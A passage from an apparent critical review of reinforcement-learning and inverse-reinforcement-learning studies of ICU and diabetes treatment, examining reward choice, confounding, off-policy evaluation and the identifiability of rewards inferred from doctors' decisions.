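Of the 740 patients whose doctors agreed with the policy, 82 die (11%). Of the other 260, 98 die (38%). The policy appears to save many lives even though the dose makes no difference.

Gottesman and colleagues added to the effect by grouping the doses doctors gave into four levels, each containing a quarter of the doses. Most doses were small, so all but the top level sat close to zero on the graph. Even a random policy therefore looked much like one that never treats.

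Jeter and colleagues argue that importance sampling has a related bias. Some very sick patients die despite excellent care, and their deaths count against the doctors. If the new policy recommends different treatment for these patients, they are dropped from its evaluation, so a policy could score well by differing from the doctors in the hardest cases. Komorowski and colleagues replied that when the policy and the doctors differ, the data allow little inference about either, regardless of which was right.

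Both points seem correct. If doctors sometimes gave such patients the recommended treatment, the patients who got it are given extra weight to represent the rest, and the estimate is right with enough data. If doctors never gave it, the hard cases are missing from the policy's score but still count in the doctors' score.

Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing patients whose illnesses are similarly severe. In the table, mortality within each row is the same at both doses, so the apparent benefit disappears. This adjustment works only for differences that the records capture. Even if it were perfect, the comparison could show that following the policy prevents deaths, but not how to weigh a death against a disability.

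### A reward that tracks survival

Another check is whether patients who survive tend to have higher total rewards than those who die. This is useful because a reward that usually rises as patients approach death probably contains an error.

However, correlation with survival is a poor way to choose between reasonable rewards. In a pool with equal numbers of patients on treatments A and B, 61.3% recover fully, 15.7% survive with a disability and 23% die. The correlation between the reward and survival is 0.906 if u, the reward for surviving with a disability, is 0.5, and 0.985 if u is 0.8. It reaches 1 only when u is 1, so a researcher who picked the reward with the highest correlation would always pick the one that ignores disability.

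Checking an assumed reward against another measure of quality leaves open whether that measure is right. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* reports that its reward closely tracks scores that a language model assigned to discharge summaries. This mainly shows that the training worked, because the reward was trained to reproduce the order of those scores.

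Correlation can also mislead about which intermediate measurements to reward. Patients with better blood pressure, urine output and oxygen levels survive more often, but Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which treatment aimed at improving each of these worsened survival. They add that senior doctors often warn junior colleagues against merely "making the numbers look good".

### What expert inspection can refute

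Experts can catch problems that a single score doesn't reveal. Jeter and colleagues trained their own version of the sepsis policy on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients had died, and the best policy's score corresponded to a mortality of about 30%. When they examined one patient's stay hour by hour, they found that the policy recommended no treatment during a long stretch when blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65. They attributed this partly to the reward, which was based on survival and included no credit for restoring blood pressure.

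Komorowski and colleagues objected that one patient proves little and that the model wasn't theirs. They added that this patient's own doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little change in dose, which suggests unusual circumstances. They also defended the reward, arguing that survival is what matters to patients and that the best blood pressure target was uncertain.

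Part of this dispute is about facts. Trials can show whether raising blood pressure to 65 saves lives, and if it does, a survival reward should lead to the right treatment given enough good data. But whether survival is all that matters is a question of values, which neither side could have answered from the records.

Experts who share a standard can often show that a reward is wrong. Gottesman and colleagues warn in their guidelines that rewarding a policy only for meeting blood pressure targets could teach it to give harmful doses of vasopressors. Nearly every doctor would reject such a policy. They can do so without putting an exact value on any outcome, because they agree that a good blood pressure reading isn't worth lasting harm.

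Even then, the reward may not be to blame. Gottesman and colleagues trained a policy that could only decide when to put patients on a ventilator, and it did so noticeably more often than doctors. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. When they let it choose fluids and vasopressors too, the overuse disappeared. An expert who saw only the first policy might have added an unnecessary penalty for ventilation to the reward.

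Expert approval can't confirm a reward either. If every expert agrees that A is the right treatment in the earlier example, their agreement rules out values of u below about 0.64 but leaves every value from there to 1. The remaining values could lead to different treatments for a patient with different risks of death and disability. Experts can narrow the range by judging more cases, but each judgement adds information about values that the records didn't contain.

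### Choosing rewards that the records can evaluate

Prasad and colleagues propose a more modest use of the records. They don't try to find the true reward. They look for "admissible" rewards, which must pass two tests:

- **Consistency.** The policy that is best under the reward must have an estimated value within a chosen range of the doctors' value under the same reward.
- **Evaluability.** The lower confidence limit on the policy's value must not fall too far below the estimate. With a tolerance of 20%, a policy with an estimated value of 50 needs a lower limit of at least 40.

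If the designer's first choice of weights fails the consistency test, the algorithm searches for the nearest weights that pass. The test is based on a sensible suspicion that the designer has forgotten something when a reward leads to treatment very unlike the doctors'.

They tried this on the decision of when to take patients off a ventilator, using 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III. The reward had penalties for more than 48 hours on the ventilator, for having to put the breathing tube back, and for abnormal vital signs while off the ventilator. The effective sample size, which is roughly the number of patients the estimate really rests on, rose for each of four starting points:

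| Penalties in the starting reward | Effective sample at the start | Effective sample after adjustment | Adjusted weights (time, tube back in, vital signs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time only | 2.0 | 13.3 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 |
| Tube back in only | 24.6 | 32.7 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 |
| Vital signs only | 113.1 | 119.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 95.6 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 |

If a designer penalizes only time on the ventilator, the resulting policy can hardly be evaluated, and it is useful to learn this before anyone uses the policy. The improvement to 13.3 is still far too small to support a confident estimate.

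The adjusted weights in the second row also include a small negative weight on the first penalty. This turns the penalty into a bonus, so the reward slightly favours keeping patients on the ventilator for longer than 48 hours. The reward in the third row gives a bonus when the tube has to be put back in. No designer could have wanted either bonus, which shows that the two tests have little to do with patients' interests.

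The admissible rewards clustered around heavy penalties for abnormal vital signs off the ventilator, which favour caution about taking patients off it. Prasad and colleagues note that doctors already tend to be too cautious, which lengthens stays and raises costs. They suggest that the method may expose this bias, but it may also preserve it. If patients would accept a higher risk of needing the tube again to get off the ventilator sooner, the right reward could fail both tests because few doctors had treated patients that way.

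Prasad and colleagues generated the data for their simulated problems from programs trained on a known, true reward. The admissible rewards tended to lie near that reward because staying close to past behaviour meant staying close to it. Drawing the same inference from hospital records requires assuming that doctors were already pursuing the right reward.

### The vasopressin study

A large study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), combined several of these checks. Doctors may add vasopressin to noradrenaline in septic shock, but nobody has established when they should. OVISS used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to train a policy that decided each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. It then tested the policy on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227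 hospitals elsewhere.

The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and noradrenaline dose. In the 227 outside hospitals, the policy recommended vasopressin for far more patients than doctors did:

| | Doctors | Learned policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time from start of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median noradrenaline dose at that point (micrograms per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
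| Median SOFA score at that point | 9 | 7 |

The policy scored 31 points higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). The adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' actions matched the policy's (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The study's policy also scored higher than doctors on each of the five components, by between 25 and 35 points. If those estimates are right, it beats the doctors under every positive weighting of the five. That doesn't show it is the best policy, because a different weighting could produce another policy that also beats the doctors but starts vasopressin at different times.

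The weights seem to matter. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC’S of AI*, describe a reward function that subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a fall in noradrenaline dose. They object that nobody calibrated these numbers against evidence and that repeated small rewards could outweigh a death.

The discount factor makes this worse. With γ = 0.99 and hourly steps, a death at hour 120 contributes only about −6.0 when discounted to the start of shock, while falls in noradrenaline dose in each of the first seven hours add up to +6.8. Vasopressin reduces the need for noradrenaline, so this kind of reward favours recommending vasopressin even if it saves no lives. This could account for some of the difference between 87% and 31%, though nobody has measured how much.

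Kalimouttou and colleagues tested other settings. The result was no longer statistically significant when they gave each component the same weight, or when they used two-hour steps. Setting γ to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The benefit may still be real, but its sensitivity to these settings makes it much less certain than it appears from the main figure.

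Murray and colleagues point out that equal weights make death count for even less, and they recommend a version in which the smaller rewards can never exceed the penalty for death. This version would be a useful test of whether the policy depends on the smaller rewards. With hourly steps, a discount factor of 0.90 leaves a death one day away with only 8% of its weight, so they seem wrong to describe all the tested factors, from 0.90 to 0.99, as strongly favouring the long term.

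Confounding remains possible too. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of following the policy and the risk of death by about 46%. The records lacked the source of infection and when doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) likewise attributes differences in survival to how sick patients were when they started vasopressin, not to the exact timing.

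### What a trial adds

A randomized trial would remove much of this uncertainty. If researchers randomly assign patients or hospitals to a policy, severity no longer determines who gets which treatment, so they can compare outcomes without importance weights. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their policy needs such trials before doctors use it, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that they plan to try it in clinical settings.

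Researchers still have to choose what a trial measures. If treatment A is better for survival and treatment B is better for full recovery, a large trial could correctly show both, but it couldn't show which outcome should decide the treatment.

Combining the outcomes into one endpoint requires weighting them, as a reward does. Some sepsis trials count how many of the first 90 days a patient spends alive and out of hospital. This measure gives a score of 0 both to a patient who dies on the first day and to one who goes home after spending all 90 days in hospital.

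Trials of vasopressin have already produced this kind of split result. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* reports that two large trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that the drug reduces the need for noradrenaline but found no overall reduction in deaths. Murray and colleagues cite pooled trial results with a relative risk of death of 0.95 and an interval from 0.87 to 1.04, compatible with a modest benefit or none. Vasopressin therefore succeeds on the noradrenaline part of the OVISS reward, but the evidence on the part that concerns death is inconclusive, except perhaps for less severely ill patients. In that group, VASST found a 90-day mortality of 35.8% with vasopressin and 46.1% without it.

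A newer trial concerns when to start vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a comparison of starting it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline per kg per minute with starting it at 0.4. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and gives 31 July 2026 as the completion date for the main measurements.

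VASSPR compares two fixed thresholds rather than testing the OVISS policy, whose median starting dose of 0.20 lies between them. It could still provide much better evidence on whether earlier vasopressin helps. If the lower threshold reduced noradrenaline doses and the need for dialysis but made no difference to deaths, doctors would have to decide whether those benefits justified giving vasopressin to many more patients.

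## Inferring the reward from what doctors did

Researchers can use medical records to choose between rewards only if they assume something about how doctors' values lead to their choices. Inverse reinforcement learning makes such an assumption and searches for a reward that would explain the treatments doctors gave, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and computes the best policy. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to put a number on a disability or an extra day on a ventilator. But doctors' choices also reflect habit, mistakes and information missing from the record, so researchers have to decide which choices to treat as evidence of good judgement.

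### How the Bayesian version works

The two earliest medical studies discussed here use a Bayesian method that Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007. It assumes that doctors usually choose the treatment with the highest Q-value under their own reward, but sometimes choose another, and that they choose a treatment less often the lower its Q-value is. The usual formula for this is the Boltzmann model:

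P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(α Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over every treatment a′ available in state s. The number α sets how closely doctors follow the Q-values. If α is 0, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always choose the treatment with the highest Q-value.

The earlier example of treatments A and B shows how the likelihood depends on the reward. If u, the worth of survival with a disability, is 0.5, A scores 0.680 and B scores 0.703. If u is 0.8, A scores 0.752 and B scores 0.725. Suppose that doctors gave A to seven out of ten patients and that α is 50. The model then gives each choice of A a probability of 0.24 if u is 0.5 and 0.79 if u is 0.8. The product of the probabilities of all ten choices is about 86 times as high when u is 0.8 as when it is 0.5.

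With α at 10, the ratio falls from 86 to 2.6, so the strength of the evidence depends on α, another number that researchers have to choose. The calculation also assumes that doctors expect A and B to have the results seen in the records. Doctors who overestimated how many lives A saves could make the same seven choices with a u of 0.5.

Real problems have many states and steps, so researchers search for good rewards by trial and error. Asoh and colleagues did it as follows in their diabetes study:

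1. Start from a random reward.
2. Compute the best policy and its Q-values under that reward.
3. Propose a slightly different reward.
4. Compute the Q-values under the proposed reward, finding a new best policy if the old one is no longer best.
5. Use the Boltzmann model to find the probability of the recorded choices under each reward, and divide the new probability by the old one.
6. If the ratio is at least 1, accept the proposal. If it is lower, accept the proposal with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise keep the old reward.
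7. Write down the current reward and go back to step 3.

In the example, the search would always accept a move from 0.5 to 0.8 but would accept the reverse move only about once in 86 tries. After many rounds, it has visited each reward roughly in proportion to that reward's probability given the records. The list from step 7 therefore shows both the best guess and how uncertain it is. All this assumes, as Asoh's group did, that every reward was equally probable before looking at the records.

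### A reward for "medium" blood sugar

The group had 801 sequences with 32,198 visits, three levels of blood sugar and 38 combinations of drug types. They let the reward depend only on the blood sugar level, so it consisted of three numbers, which they required to add up to 1. They set α to 1 and moved through the possible rewards in steps of 0.01.

The search found a reward of 0.98 for medium blood sugar and 0.01 each for normal and severe levels, with a probability close to 1. Taken literally, these rewards imply that the doctors wanted to keep their patients' blood sugar too high and valued a normal level no more than a dangerous one.

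Asoh and colleagues found this counterintuitive. They suggested that keeping patients at the medium level may have been the best the doctors could hope for, since patients were at that level in 65% of visits. The result can also be defended on medical grounds, because "medium" meant an HbA1c between 6.0 and 8.0, and doctors commonly aim for about 7. They don't aim lower partly because pushing HbA1c down further with drugs can cause dangerously low blood sugar.

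However, the inferred reward does not explain the doctors' prescriptions well, since the best policy under it did not closely resemble them. That policy gave two types of drug at the normal level, four at the medium level, and only one, a DPP-4 inhibitor, at the severe level. It is odd to give the patients with the worst blood sugar a single type of drug and no insulin.

The group's handling of rare treatments may have contributed. To avoid probabilities of zero, they added one imaginary visit to every count. If no severe patient had received a drug combination, the model would give it a one-in-three chance of leading to each level at the next visit. That could easily look better than the drugs severe patients took.

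### How much the prescriptions mattered

Asoh and colleagues' formula suggests a simpler explanation for the 0.98. The usual Boltzmann model divides by a sum over the treatments available to the patient, but theirs sums over every treatment in every state, or 3 × 38 = 114 combinations. It therefore treats each visit as if the doctor had chosen the patient's blood sugar level along with the drugs. A reward can then score well just by putting a high value on the most common level, whatever the doctors prescribed.

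The following check is a new calculation from the paper's published figures and does not appear in the paper itself. Asoh and colleagues report the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of the records, for three rewards. Each reward gives 0.98 to a different level. Dividing by the 32,198 visits gives an average per visit, where a number closer to zero means a better fit. The last column shows what the formula would give if the drugs had no effect and only the present reward counted:

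| Level with the 0.98 | Share of visits | Published log-likelihood | Per visit | Per visit from the shares alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 17.8% | −159,878 | −4.97 | −5.00 |
| Medium | 65.0% | −143,568 | −4.46 | −4.54 |
| Severe | 17.2% | −162,928 | −5.06 | −5.01 |

Under those two assumptions, the Q-value of every treatment is simply the reward for the patient's present level. For the medium row, the average is

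0.65 × 0.98 + 0.35 × 0.01 − ln[38 × (e^0.98 + 2e^0.01)] = 0.64 − 5.18 = −4.54

This calculation uses no prescriptions, yet medium blood sugar still scores clearly higher than normal or severe. The share of visits at each level alone accounts for about 90% of medium's published lead over normal and 77% of its lead over severe. If 65% of visits had been at the severe level instead, the same calculation would have implied that doctors wanted severe blood sugar.

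Dividing over only the treatments gives a different answer. If the drugs have no effect, each of the 38 combinations has a probability of 1/38 at every level, so all three rewards tie at −ln 38, or about −3.64, per visit. They should tie, because we can't tell which level a doctor is aiming for from choices between drugs that do nothing.

The check suggests that the mix of patients produced the 0.98, but doesn't prove it, because real drugs have effects and the published Q-values include later rewards. Asoh and colleagues also don't report the discount factor, so nobody can reproduce those values exactly from the paper. The paper may misprint the formula, and the program may have divided over treatments only, but that seems unlikely because the published averages are all well below −3.64 and close to what the printed formula gives. In the comparison of the three rewards, the paper prints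 the small values as 0.1 instead of 0.01, probably by mistake, since the three would then add up to more than 1. Using 0.1 in the check still leaves medium well ahead.

A mistake in the model would also produce a near-certain result, because small differences add up over so many visits. The log-likelihood is only 0.51 per visit higher under the medium reward than under the normal one, but over 32,198 visits the difference adds up to 16,310, which makes the records e^16,310 times as probable under the medium reward.

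### Seven weights for ventilation

A reward with more terms has more weights to infer from doctors' choices. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017) wrote a reward with seven terms for deciding when to take patients off a ventilator and how much to sedate them. They found that the resulting policies were quite sensitive to the weights on these terms, and suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a more principled way to choose the weights.

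Yu and colleagues took up the suggestion in 2019. They kept the seven terms, required the weights to be between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and inferred them with the Bayesian method. Their formula normalizes over treatments only, so it avoids the problem in the diabetes study.

| Weight | What it applies to | Inferred value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within their target ranges | 0.26 |
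| C2 | Penalty for a change of more than 20% between measurements | 0.06 |
| C3 | Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C4 | Staying off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| C5 | Penalty for each oxygen-related criterion not met while off the ventilator | 0.08 |
| C6 | Staying on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| C7 | Penalty for going back on the ventilator | 0.02 |

The study used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III in which patients had received the sedative propofol, with 566 for training and 141 for testing. Every ten minutes, the policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four levels of sedation to give. The study excluded patients who died, and the reward has no term for death, so the inferred weights can't show how much extra risk of death doctors would accept to get a patient off the ventilator sooner, which is arguably the most important tradeoff in the decision.

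Yu and colleagues concluded that doctors prioritize stable vital signs and the penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, because C1 and C6 came out largest. The conclusion about ventilator time depends on the sign of the C6 term.

Both papers describe the C6 term as a cost but print it with a plus sign. Prasad and colleagues don't give values for their weights, so the weights could have been negative. Yu and colleagues allowed only weights from 0 to 1. In their formula as printed, staying on the ventilator therefore adds 0.28 to the reward every ten minutes, while staying off adds at most 0.12.

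The results offer a clue to which sign the program used. Yu and colleagues compared the inferred weights with equal weights and three random sets, and counted how often each resulting policy matched the doctors on the test patients:

| Weights | C4 (staying off) | C6 (staying on) | Ventilator matched | Sedation matched | Both matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inferred | 0.12 | 0.28 | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
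| Equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random, first set | 0.19 | 0.07 | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random, second set | 0.18 | 0.10 | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random, third set | 0.21 | 0.04 | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

The two policies that matched nearly every ventilator decision had a C6 at least as large as C4, while the three that matched less than half had a smaller C6. This would make sense if C6 were a bonus and most recorded steps were on a ventilator, because a large bonus would lead the policy to keep patients there. If C6 were a penalty, all five sets of weights would favour taking patients off the ventilator, and the inferred weights would do so most strongly. It is hard to see why the policy from the inferred weights would then match the doctors best.

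Five sets of weights are too few to tell whether the program used the printed sign, especially since the other terms differ too. If it did, the largest inferred weight is a bonus for keeping patients on the ventilator, the opposite of what the paper reports.

The match rates also give little reason to prefer the inferred weights to equal ones. The rates differ by 0.4 percentage points, or about 600 of the 150,100 test steps, which is fewer than the average test patient contributed (about 1,065). The two sets of weights are quite different, yet they match the doctors' choices almost equally well. Researchers had proved well before 2019 that many different rewards can lead to the same best policy.

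Doctors seldom change a patient's ventilator status from one ten-minute step to the next, so the 99.7% match on ventilator decisions is less impressive than it looks. If they changed it three times in an average stay, a rule that never changed it would also match 99.7% of the time. Sedation is a better test, and the inferred reward matched only 54.2% of those decisions.

Yu and colleagues also split the test patients by how well their treatment had gone. They called a case "expert" if the patient had needed the breathing tube only once and had passed the tests of breathing without help. The policy from the inferred weights matched 44.5% of sedation choices in these cases and 63.4% in cases where the patient had needed the tube more than once. The inferred reward is supposed to capture expert judgement, but its policy agreed most with doctors in the cases that the study itself counted as the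 worst treated. Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer. The labels are also doubtful, because a patient can need the tube again after a good decision.

Even the weight on vital signs is hard to interpret. The formula compares each measurement with its limits using a smooth curve that goes from low to high over a few units. If the measurements enter in their usual units, a rise in heart rate from 125 to 135 lowers this part of the reward by about 1 before weighting, while a life-threatening fall in blood pH from 7.4 to 7.0 lowers it by 0.1 at most. Some of the apparent importance of heart rate could therefore come from the units.

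### Rewards that a doctor can read

In both studies, the researchers decided in advance what the reward could depend on and inferred only a few numbers. Later methods fix less in advance. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, studied the treatment of low blood pressure with fluids and vasopressors, using the records of 16,502 patients from MIMIC-III. They wanted a reward flexible enough to reproduce doctors' treatment and simple enough for a doctor to check.

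The method trains a treatment policy against a second model, called a discriminator. The policy treats simulated patients, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's steps from those of real doctors. Steps that look like a doctor's earn a higher reward, and the policy trains on that reward until the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart. To keep the simulation realistic, each simulated patient moves to a next state that the records show for a similar patient on the same treatment. The policy starts as a copy of the doctors' behavior so that it doesn't begin with treatments the data can't support.

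They then split the learned reward into a part that depends only on the patient's state and a potential-based shaping term, which doesn't change which policy is best. The first part, which is the readable one, sorts blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate into low, medium and high, and gives a number to each of the 243 possible combinations. Only about 73 of these numbers were large enough to matter.

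A practising intensive care doctor reviewed the inferred reward and agreed with most of its highest and lowest values. The reward was high when blood pressure and urine output were high, and low when they were low and the heart was racing. Some of the intermediate values made less sense to him. For example, the reward sometimes penalized creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, more than blood pressure, although fluids and vasopressors affect creatinine much less.

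When the researchers repeated the training, the best and worst combinations stayed much the same, but the order of those in between varied. This limits how useful the reward is, because doctors need it for cases where one measurement improves and another gets worse. They need little help ranking a patient who is well on all five measurements above one who is ill on all five.

The policy from the readable reward also matched fewer of the doctors' actions on held-out patients, 64.4% compared with 71.1% for a reward without the 243-cell restriction. The copy of the doctors that the training started from matched 73.7%, as expected, because copying is the direct way to match. The reason to infer a reward must therefore be that doctors can learn from reading it or that it carries over well to new situations. The study tested only whether doctors can learn from reading it.

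In *OMG-RL*, Lim and Lee (2024) instead trained a neural network to learn a reward for dosing heparin directly from doctors' doses, noting that earlier medical studies still relied on a few indicators chosen in advance. The learned reward can reflect considerations that nobody thought to list. But a doctor can't read a neural network as a table, so it is harder to notice when the reward reflects something irrelevant. To show that the approach worked, they relied on a blood-clotting test called aPTT, the single indicator that earlier researchers had written into their rewards.

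### Which doctors to trust

The methods described so far treat the doctors in the records as good decision-makers who make some random mistakes. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that their "clinician policy" is a mixture of decisions by many people. If some of those people were wrong in a consistent way, the inferred reward will partly reflect their errors.

In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024), Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues tried to remove such errors by relying on what most doctors did. They used records of 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis from MIMIC-IV. They first inferred a reward from all the patients, then scored each stay by how far the doctors' treatments fell short of the best available ones under that reward. Finally, they dropped the worst-scoring half of the stays and inferred a new reward from the rest.

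The first reward comes from the same doctors whose mistakes the method is meant to find. Bovenzi and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest removing fewer stays at a time over several rounds. The score also depends only on the patient's expected state one step after each treatment, so a treatment that helps later but not immediately counts against the doctor.

The researchers found no association between being dropped and dying in hospital, for either low blood pressure (p = 0.29) or sepsis (p = 0.51). If the method were finding bad decisions, one might expect more deaths among the patients it dropped. The researchers rightly point out that death is only one outcome and that patients start out in different conditions, but there is still little evidence that the dropped decisions were worse and not merely unusual. Stays with low scores did tend to end in states with lower rewards, but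 those rewards came from the same procedure.

Some of the inferred rewards are also strange. In the 25 sepsis states with the highest rewards after pruning, the average patient was breathing 100% oxygen. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and doctors give pure oxygen to people whose lungs are failing badly. Yet the paper describes these states as closer to clinical norms. The 100% figure could come from an error in the data, perhaps introduced when the researchers filled in missing measurements, but dropping half the stays didn't correct it.

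The choice to trust the majority also affects the study's conclusion about fairness. Among patients with low blood pressure, Black patients' treatment fell further short of the consensus than White patients' did, by 0.0098 on a reward scale from −1 to 1 (p = 0.026). Bovenzi and colleagues take this to mean that Black patients would benefit more from standard treatment. That may well be right, and it fits other research on unequal care, but the calculation supports it only if the consensus reward is a good measure of patients' health, which the study did not establish.

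#### Ranking decisions by rule

Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Imitator*, don't rely on the majority. They judge each decision by the patient's next measurements, not by whether the patient survived, using rules they wrote with clinicians. In one of their rules for sepsis, a decision gets a point for each of these changes over the next four hours:

- the SOFA score rises
- lactate rises and is above 2
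- mean blood pressure falls and is below 65

A decision counts as poor if it gets more points than the average for similar patients. The researchers train one policy to imitate the poor decisions and a second to imitate the remaining decisions while avoiding the poor ones. A third policy mixes the choices of these two equally. They apply all three to the recorded states of other patients. They then train a neural network to give the highest total reward to the second policy's treatments, less to the mixture's, and the least to the first policy's. This ranking partly resembles the approach in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, which learns rewards from clinical notes.

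The advantage is that the reward doesn't have to treat everything doctors did as good. But the rule now determines what counts as good, and it uses much the same measurements as earlier hand-written rewards and has the same problem with vasopressors. Starting noradrenaline raised the invented sepsis patient's SOFA score by 2, although blood pressure and lactate both improved. The decision therefore gets a point, and it counts as poor under the rule if similar patients average less than one.

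Other parts of the training may offset this, since the final policies recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. On the sepsis data, Perera and colleagues estimate a mortality of 11.9% for their best policy, compared with 14.8% for the best competing method and 21.4% for the doctors. The estimate is fragile, partly because the effective sample size was 860 out of 37,915 treatment steps, about 2%. To get the mortality figures, the researchers grouped recorded stays by expected return and counted the deaths in each group. Patients with high expected returns may simply have been less ill.

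For diabetes, the rule marks a decision as poor if both HbA1c and fasting blood sugar rise afterwards. This assumes that lower is better, even for a patient whose doctor eased off treatment because blood sugar was getting too low. Taken at face value, the reward that Asoh and colleagues inferred would score that decision as good. The two studies therefore imply opposite goals for diabetes treatment. Asoh and colleagues' goal comes from a formula that may have measured the mix of patients, while the other comes from a rule that the researchers wrote themselves.

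#### Doubting the record instead of the doctor

Doctors may also look wrong because they saw something the record leaves out. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which treatment A is right for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B is right for everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, and doctors always choose correctly. If the data don't include blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning will infer that B is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

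Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors were right. They infer one reward for all patients, then look for the smallest adjustments to it for each patient that would make the doctors' choices look close to optimal. They use the size of these adjustments to estimate how much information the records lack.

They tested this on simulated navigation tasks where they deliberately hid information. The average adjustment was 1.1 or 1.2 when the hidden information was a single yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 when it was two independent facts. On MIMIC-IV records of patients with low blood pressure, the shared reward alone matched 63.2% of doctors' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89.4%. The average adjustment was 5.6 when the model had all the recorded measurements and 13.7 when it had only the time, so the adjustment does depend on how much information the model has.

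The rise to 89.4% is weak evidence that the reward is right, because the method fits the adjustments to the same choices it then tries to match. It uses up to 120 numbers for each patient, one for each of four treatments at thirty points in the range of measurements. Benac and colleagues present the adjustments as a measure of possible missing information, not as a better way to predict treatment. But an adjustment can have other causes, since a doctor who made a mistake, or who cared more about side effects than colleagues did, would need one too.

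Some researchers want to collect better evidence about disagreements instead of interpreting past ones. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) objects to treating departures from the consensus as errors, and proposes learning from cases where doctors override an AI system's recommendation. An override at least shows which option the doctor rejected. Ordinary records rarely show this, so researchers have to guess which alternatives the doctor considered.

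Leo Benac and Finale Doshi-Velez worked on both the pruning study and the missing-information study. The two studies use the same database and medical problem but treat unusual decisions in opposite ways. Suppose a patient's chart shows a mean blood pressure of 50 and the doctor gives no vasopressor, although most doctors would. The pruning method counts this against the doctor and may drop the whole stay. The missing-information method assumes the doctor had a good reason. For example, the reading could have come from a faulty sensor while the patient was sitting up and talking. But the doctor may instead have been busy with someone else and noticed an hour too late. These two cases can look identical in a table of half-hourly or hourly measurements.

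## Why doctors' choices are consistent with many rewards

Even if doctors never made mistakes and the records left nothing out, researchers couldn't recover the reward from doctors' choices alone, because many different rewards would lead doctors to give the same treatments. With unlimited data, researchers would know exactly which treatments doctors give in every state and how patients respond. But the reward usually still wouldn't be identifiable, meaning that the data and the model's assumptions wouldn't determine it uniquely.

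*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which formally introduced the method, described this problem and identified every reward under which a given policy is optimal. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) restates the condition as a set of inequalities. In every state, trying a different treatment once and then returning to the policy must never give a higher expected total reward. Any constant reward, including 0 everywhere, meets this condition for every policy because all treatments then tie.

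Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This avoids constant rewards, but it is only a convention for picking one reward from many, and doctors may well regard two treatments as nearly equal.

### What doctors' choices can't reveal

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave different kinds of behaviour the same. Their results assume unlimited data and a single, unchanging environment:

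| What researchers observe | Changes to the reward that they can't detect |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors who always choose a best treatment, and use every treatment that ties for best | Any change that keeps the same treatments best in every state |
| Doctors who follow the Boltzmann model, with α known | Potential-based shaping, and moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same |
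| People who compare whole stays, with Boltzmann errors | Shaping with a potential that is equal in all starting states, and any change to moves that never occur |
| People who compare parts of stays, with Boltzmann errors | Any change to moves that are impossible |

Doctors who always choose the treatment they consider best reveal the least about their reward function. For example, if doctors always choose treatment A over treatment B, their u could be any value above about 0.64. Doctors who follow the Boltzmann model reveal more, because how often they choose A depends on how much better they consider it.

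Errors make comparisons more informative for the same reason. Someone who never made an error might always rank full recovery above disability and disability above death, which fits every u between 0 and 1. If the person errs more often when two outcomes are close in value, the error rate shows how close they are, but only if the errors follow the assumed formula.

### A reward that seems to favour severe illness

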